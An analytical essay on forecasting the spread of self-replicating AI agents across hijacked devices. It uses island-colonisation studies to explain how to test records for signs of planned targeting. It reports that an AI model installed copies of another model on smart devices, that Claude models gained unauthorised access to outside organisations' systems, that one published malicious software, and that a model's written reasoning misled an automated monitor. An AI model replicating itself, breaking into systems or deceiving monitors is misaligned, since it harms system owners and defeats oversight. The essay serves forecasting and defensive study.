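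GLM-5.2 was much too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server. It installed a different model on them, roughly a ninetieth of its size. The experiment therefore produced no growth under the rule that only offspring able to reproduce count as new units. It does show that a large model can carry out the steps. Zhou and Freeman infer from past progress that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. They base this on a general index of AI capability, which may be a poor guide to one particular task.

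The devices are also very slow. Fifteen television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At the speeds measured on such boxes, setting up the 9-billion-parameter model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours, and setting up one with 26 billion parameters would take 71 to 150 hours.

The researchers based their estimate of how large the population could get on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million members at its peak. If each copy of the 26-billion-parameter model ran on fifteen devices, a network of that size could support about 133,000 copies. Together, the copies would have the computing capacity of only about 40 high-end processors, so even a very large population could do rather little.

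Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 agent-years. That is a fair estimate of the total work, which a growing population would share. If each infected device immediately became an agent and infected another every 28 hours, with no failures or losses, the population would reach two million in about 24 days. If it took fifteen devices to run one agent, and each device still took 28 hours to set up, each agent would need fifteen setups to produce another, and the population would take about seven months to reach two million devices. Failures and losses would lengthen both times or stop the growth.

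AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman call their estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet. It also quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who finds the results unsurprising but notes that nobody has independently verified them.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, raises a more basic objection. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he argues that the experiment involved a trivial break-in and fell short of full propagation. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordination program on each device, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, infected devices could multiply much faster than AI units, because a small program is quick to copy. Defenders might also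 find it easier to respond, since they could focus on the fewer machines that run the model.

The timing is also uncertain. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027, though he thinks Anthropic may know more than he does. The difference of about half a year is small compared with the uncertainty about losses, which none of these experiments measured.

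### When a slower generation gives faster growth

A slow network can keep growing if each compromised device infects enough others, as Anthropic argues in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). To make that exact, let R be the average number of successful offspring a unit produces and T the length of a generation. If each unit is replaced by its offspring at the end of a generation, the growth rate is:

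r = ln R / T

A unit that inspects sites carefully takes longer over each generation but may produce more surviving offspring. The table compares three populations that each start with one unit. The last row assumes that offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution.

| | Hasty | Careful | Very careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a generation | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
| Successful offspring per unit | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |
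| Doubling time | 3.8 days | 1.9 days | 5 days |
| Average size after 30 days | 237 | 59,049 | 64 |
| Chance that the founder's line lasts | 31% | 94% | 98% |

The careful population grows twice as fast as the hasty one, although each of its generations takes three times as long. It would still grow faster if its generations took any time under about six days. Where the wave-speed formula applies, doubling the growth rate r would raise the speed of the front by about 40 per cent.

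The very careful population is the most likely to persist but the smallest after a month, so a forecaster who judged danger by early growth would rank it as the least dangerous. That ranking might be right, but only if defenders could find and remove every unit within the month.

Because inspection also carries a risk of discovery, R should count only the offspring a unit produces before somebody shuts it down.

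Choosing sites carefully can help a population more when copying is already slow, provided that good sites are scarce enough to be worth looking for. Suppose units that skip inspection average 1.2 successful offspring, and inspecting sites adds ten hours to each generation. For a household-device population that needs 28 hours to set up a copy, inspection makes each generation about a third longer and speeds up growth if it raises the average to about 1.3 offspring. For a population that copies itself in 54 minutes, the same ten hours make each generation twelve times as long, so inspection would have to raise the average to about nine.

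## Check the records for signs of planning

Before choosing between the blind formulas and the altered ones, a forecaster can check past arrivals for signs of planning. The usual test is to assume that nobody planned, simulate blind arrivals many times under conditions as close as possible to the real ones, and count how often the simulations produce a pattern at least as striking as the one in the records. If they often do, the pattern is little evidence of planning. If they almost never do, something in the blind model is wrong, but it may not be the assumption that nobody planned.

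### Four hits out of eight

Suppose eight AI units settle on a large network, four of them at sites that rank among the most valuable 5 per cent. (The numbers in the worked examples below are invented unless they come from a named study.) If all sites are equally exposed to arrivals, the chance of four or more such hits is:

P(4 or more) = Σ C(8, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(8 − i), for i from 4 to 8

Here C(8, i) is the number of ways to pick i arrivals out of eight. The sum is about 0.0004, so blind arrivals would do this about 4 times in 10,000.

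But valuable sites also tend to be busy, and the answer depends heavily on how busy they are.

| Share of all traffic that goes to the valuable sites | Average hits among eight blind arrivals | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 5.6% |
| 40% | 3.2 | 41% |

Traffic is also an imperfect measure if the records contain only successes. Suppose the valuable sites receive 20 per cent of attempts, but attempts there succeed three times as often as elsewhere. Those sites then account for 43 per cent of settlements, and the chance of four or more hits is 47 per cent.

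The chance that the arrivals were blind also differs from the chance that blind arrivals would produce the pattern. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent belief in planning and thinks planners would produce this pattern 90 per cent of the time. If all sites have equal exposure, that belief should rise above 99 per cent. If the valuable sites receive 40 per cent of traffic, it should rise only to 20 per cent. A forecaster who is 80 per cent sure that exposure is equal, and otherwise expects the valuable sites to receive 40 per cent of traffic, should reach about 55 per cent. A modest doubt about exposure therefore makes the pattern much weaker evidence of planning, even if blind arrivals would be very unlikely to produce it under equal exposure.

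The forecaster also has to define "valuable" before looking at the hits, because almost any eight sites have something in common. If the forecaster tries twenty unrelated definitions, and blind arrivals would satisfy each one 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one fits by luck is about 64 per cent.

### When the blind model fails for an animal that can't plan

Biologists build blind models of this kind for islands. *Gene Flow Complicates Phylogenetic Inference in an Archipelago Radiation*, a study of animals that fly between the Solomon Islands, multiplies the number of animals that set out, the chance that a random heading leads to a given island, and the chance of completing a flight of that length. For AI units, the counterparts would be the number of attempts, the share of randomly chosen connections that lead to a given site, and the chance that an attempt gets through.

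*Species Interactions during Diversification and Community Assembly in an Island Radiation* simulated shrews crossing between islands at random, though more often to nearby ones, until they had colonised eight islands. The real shrews' present distribution requires at least ten crossings. With nine islands in the model, the simulated shrews needed ten crossings or fewer in at most 1.7 per cent of runs. That share was 14 per cent when the model had fourteen islands and long crossings were fairly likely.

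A forecaster using the usual 5 per cent cut-off would therefore reject blind arrival with nine islands and accept it with fourteen. Nobody thinks shrews plan sea crossings, so the likelier explanation for the 1.7 per cent is that they made more than ten crossings, since ten was only the minimum.

### Four signs and their innocent explanations

Target selection, learning, timing and reactions to defenders should each leave a different pattern in the records, but each pattern can also arise without planning.

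| Pattern in the records | How it can arise without planning | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable sites receive more than their share of arrivals | They have more traffic, or their owners watch more closely | Sites reached against sites exposed |
| Success rises with attempt number | Defenders remove the clumsiest units first, or somebody publishes a new flaw | The same units' success rates over time |
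| Attempts cluster in time | Units share a schedule, or people search the records in bursts | The start of each attempt against the time when the unit could first have acted |
| Attempts at other sites rise after defenders secure one | Traffic is growing everywhere, or units work down a fixed list | Trends at similar sites where nobody changed the defences |

When defenders remove the weakest units, the result can look like learning. Suppose half of the units are strong and succeed 10 per cent of the time, and half are weak and succeed 2 per cent of the time. Defenders have a 50 per cent chance of catching a weak unit after each failure, but they never catch the strong ones. The success rate then rises from 6 per cent on first attempts to 9 per cent on fifth attempts, although no unit has improved.

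Records of successes alone are also misleading about timing. In the earlier example, one week in ten was favourable, and attempts in those weeks succeeded ten times as often. Blind arrivals would make only 10 per cent of their attempts in favourable weeks, but 53 per cent of their successes would fall in those weeks. A forecaster who saw only the successes might conclude that blind arrivals were timing their attempts.

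If defending one site displaces attempts to others, attempts at the open sites should rise. A drop in attempts at the secured site is weaker evidence, because owners often add defences after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.

### Did people first reach Australia by accident?

Archaeologists have used the same kind of test on human voyages. When sea levels were lower during the Ice Age, Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea formed a single continent called Sahul. People reached it at least 50,000 years ago through the islands of Wallacea, in what is now eastern Indonesia. This took several sea crossings, at least one of them close to 100 kilometres. Some researchers took these crossings as evidence of seafaring, while others argued that floods or tsunamis could have carried people across on rafts of vegetation.

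In *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident*, Bird, Condie and colleagues (2019) simulated vessels at 17 possible crossing points, using up to 15 years of modern wind and current data. In one version, vessels left on every day of the year and drifted for four days, because people's chances of survival in the tropics without water fall quickly after three or four days. In an "intentional" version, vessels left in a favourable week and made half a knot of headway (about 0.9 kilometres an hour) in a chosen direction.

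Every route included at least one crossing that blind vessels completed at most 6.5 per cent of the time. Among vessels travelling with intention, 13 to 89 per cent completed the final crossing on the northern route through New Guinea, depending on where they started. On the southern route through Timor, 25 to 53 per cent did.

Timing seems to have mattered more than paddling. At the most promising starting point for the final crossing, 25 per cent of blind vessels arrived within four days. Of those that left in the best weeks, 83 per cent did so without paddling. Paddling at half a knot raised that to more than 90 per cent and cut the journey to two days.

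*Discovering the opposite shore*, which models earlier humans crossing sea straits, reports a similar gap, with success rates of about 4 per cent for drifting and 63 per cent for directed rafting. But the drifters were mostly under water while the rafters sat on their rafts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of better equipment.

A crossing could still have been accidental even if each drifting group had only a small chance of completing it. If one group drifted out to sea each century and each had a 5.4 per cent chance, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty groups in 2,000 years succeeded. Bird and colleagues therefore added births and deaths to the drift model. At random intervals, the sea washed groups of 10 to 100 adults off an island. Groups that landed could die out, or grow and have some of their own people washed out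 to sea.

The chance of reaching Sahul by accident stayed below 5 per cent unless at least 40 adults drifted out to sea at least once every 20 years. For a population to have an 80 per cent chance of lasting there, about 50 adults had to drift across every seven years, even on the easier northern route. Bird and colleagues considered accidents this large and frequent unrealistic, and concluded that people had crossed on purpose.

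By the same method, accidental settlement remains possible for some islands. In some months, more than half of blind vessels reached Sulawesi or Lombok, the first step towards Flores, and earlier human species had up to a million years to drift there. Bird and colleagues accept that chance could explain those settlements. The University of Tokyo's *Ancient voyages* (2020) also describes the settlement of Flores by the small extinct species *Homo floresiensis* as apparently accidental.

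Animals also provide a useful comparison, one that doesn't depend on a drift model. Stegodonts, extinct relatives of elephants, reached several of the islands, but neither they nor any other medium-sized or large mammal reached Sahul before modern humans did. On a computer network, a forecaster could compare where AI units arrive with where simpler programs do, such as worms that pick their targets at random.

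The weakest part of the drift test is its assumption that blind vessels left equally often on every day of the year. People probably fished and travelled more in some seasons than in others, so busy seasons pose the same problem as busy sites. If half of all accidents had happened in the best weeks for the final crossing, more than 40 per cent of drifting groups would have arrived, instead of 25 per cent.

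### How many founders did Sahul need?

The case against accident also depends on how many people a lasting population required. Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, simulated population survival using birth and death rates from modern hunter-gatherers. If 1,300 to 1,550 founders arrived together, the risk of the population falling below 50 people, which the study counted as loss, was about 10 per cent over 100 generations. Ten groups of about 130 did equally well if they arrived over 700 to 900 years.

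These figures probably overstate what an accidental settlement would have needed. The simulated population doubled only about once in 190 years, because Bradshaw and colleagues chose the slowest-growing of three sets of rates. The fastest-growing set, from Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory around 1960, implies doubling in about 35 years. Bradshaw and colleagues had good reason to avoid that set, which probably missed many infant deaths, but even somewhat faster growth would reduce the number of founders required. A 10 per cent risk is also a cautious standard. People had to succeed only once, and the group that succeeded could have started with a one-in-five chance of lasting.

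Other models make accidental colonisation more plausible. Ruxton and Wilkinson (2012), in *Population trajectories for accidental versus planned colonisation of islands*, found that an accidental group was about half as likely to succeed as a planned party of the same size. A few more accidental arrivals over the following centuries could make up for that difference.

*A demographic test of accidental versus intentional island colonization by Pleistocene humans* (Ihara, Ikeya and colleagues, 2020) compared planned groups of unrelated young men and women, in equal numbers, to households that currents had carried away. Planned groups of ten or fewer could succeed at plausible birth and death rates. Households usually did much worse, but under a small range of favourable rates they had a reasonable chance even with no later arrivals. Ihara and colleagues therefore conclude that accidental colonization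 "cannot be totally excluded".

Estimates for New Zealand, which was settled much later, fall in between. According to *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, about 500 Polynesians founded its population in the thirteenth century. They lived very differently from Ice Age hunter-gatherers, so this is only a loose comparison.

Deliberate voyaging still looks like the better explanation for how people reached Sahul, mainly because the route required several difficult crossings. But the case is weaker than the figure of 1,300 founders makes it seem, because the number of founders needed might be anywhere from about ten to more than a thousand.

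### Buoys instead of simulated boats

People settled the Ryukyu Islands, a chain between Taiwan and the main islands of Japan, about 35,000 to 30,000 years ago. Those who came from the south had to cross the Kuroshio, one of the strongest ocean currents in the world. In *Palaeolithic voyage for invisible islands beyond the horizon* (2020), Kaifu, Kuo and colleagues doubted that simulations such as Bird's reproduce real drift accurately enough, so they used the tracks of satellite buoys that drifted through the area between 1989 and 2017.

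The Kuroshio caught 114 of the 122 buoys that started near the east coast of Taiwan. Five of those 114 crossed it, and three (about 3 per cent) came within 20 kilometres of the southern or central Ryukyus. With so few buoys, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 7.5 per cent. Another 16 buoys started from the northern Philippines, and one of them passed near the islands, probably because of a typhoon.

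An accidental crossing is less likely once we account for the seasons. Four of the five buoys from Taiwan that crossed the current did so during the winter monsoon, when rough seas would have kept most people ashore.

Kaifu and colleagues also distinguish accidental arrival from accidental migration. Among the Amis of Taiwan, for example, men and women didn't share fishing boats, so a drifting boat could not have started a population. Kaifu and colleagues think a successful settlement would have needed several families to land at almost the same time, and consider it virtually impossible that separate boats brought them by accident. If two boats drift independently and each has a 3 per cent chance of arriving, both arrive about 9 times in 10,000. But two boats in the same storm might well drift together, and the chance that both arrive could then be much closer to 3 per cent.

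In a release from the University of Tokyo, Kaifu calls drift "almost impossible" as an explanation for migration in this region. He also co-wrote the paper by Ihara and colleagues that leaves open the possibility of accidental migration. The two views are consistent because the current makes the Ryukyus unusually hard to reach.

Rejecting drift would be weak evidence of planning if people could not have made the crossing deliberately. The National Museum of Nature and Science (2025) reports that five people paddled a dugout canoe made with stone axes from Taiwan to Yonaguni, the nearest of the islands, in 45 hours. This shows that the voyage was possible, but one crossing by people who knew the island was there is weak evidence of how often Ice Age crews would have succeeded.

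Accidental drifting might also have led to planning. Fourteen of the buoys left the current and returned to Taiwan's coastal waters. Kaifu and colleagues speculate that people who drifted away and got home could have passed on what they learned about the current. If so, people may have begun planning voyages only after earlier accidental ones, and a test that pools all the voyages would miss the change.

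### How a second search changed the record

Unlike archaeologists, who have few records to work with, AI companies have an enormous number, but the incidents they know about depend on where and how they have searched.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the access.

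In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026; the other three dated from April or later. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Each run involved only one Claude instance, so the incidents provide no evidence about populations, but they show how easily a forecaster could misread such records.

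The number of incidents rose between the first scan and the last, but the rate per transcript fell about 2,500-fold, from about 2 per 100,000 to less than 1 per 100 million. The rate fell because the larger collection included many transcripts from tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A meaningful rate would count only runs in which a model had both an open connection and a reason to attack something.

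The last scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that detects only 70 per cent of incidents would find all four about 24 per cent of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to spot than any not yet found.

Discovery dates are also misleading, as they are for some of the lags in plant invasions. Anthropic started looking for incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests and reported on 4 August. A forecaster who plotted these incidents by report date would see a sudden burst in the summer of 2026.

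Exposure can explain two features of the incidents that look like careful target selection. Four of the six runs in the first review attacked the same company because all four were runs of the same test, whose fictional target happened to share that company's name. In another incident, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms. Such firms automatically install new software to check it, so hardly anyone else was exposed in the hour or so before the hosting site took the malicious software down.

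Uneven detection can create the same illusion. In the example of eight arrivals, suppose that all sites are equally exposed, but owners of valuable sites notice 80 per cent of arrivals and other owners notice 20 per cent. Valuable sites then account for 17 per cent of recorded arrivals, and the chance that four or more of eight recorded arrivals are at valuable sites rises from 0.04 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

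### What the agent writes about its plan

AI transcripts often include a model's written reasoning, but this may not be enough to establish whether the model planned. In July, Anthropic concluded that models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, relying largely on what the models had written. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed.

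Anthropic showed separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without context. These instances judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the original model had clearly described only about 1 per cent that way. Its reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 50 per cent of the model's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning but only about 1 per cent when it could.

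Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Signs that it was using the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the internet might be real, but barely changed its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from continuing by the same route.

Researchers could use reruns like these to test for planning directly, which is impossible with birds or Ice Age voyagers. They could change only which simulated site looks most valuable. A unit that selects targets by value should then change its destination, while a blind one should not. They could test timing the same way, by changing when the favourable week comes.

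### What to record about failed attempts

A log of AI units' attempts would have to include failures, as the records of bird introductions do. It would also have to include several things that nobody recorded about the birds.

- **Each attempt:** the site, the start time, the outcome and the reason it ended. Without the failures, a forecaster can't calculate success by attempt number.
- **The unit:** its identity, its parent and any memory it shares with others. Ten attempts by units that share a memory are not ten independent attempts.
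- **The alternatives:** which sites the unit could have reached, and which it inspected and rejected. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one organisation's system, so a list of victims would leave out nearly all of its choices.
- **The delay:** when the unit could first have acted, and what it knew at that time. A late attempt by a unit that has just arrived is not evidence of waiting.
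- **The defences:** what protected each site during the attempt, and when that changed.
- **The search:** which records people checked, how they checked them and what share of known cases their method finds.

Searchers could estimate the share of incidents a scan finds by hiding harmless test cases among the real records. If the scan finds 90 of 100 test cases and four real incidents, the best estimate of the true number of incidents is 4/0.9, or about 4.4, provided that real incidents are no harder to spot than the test cases.

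No single organisation could compile the whole log. A company can see attempts against its own computers but not the sites a unit passed over. An AI developer can see what its agents do on its own systems, but not what copies of them do on somebody else's.
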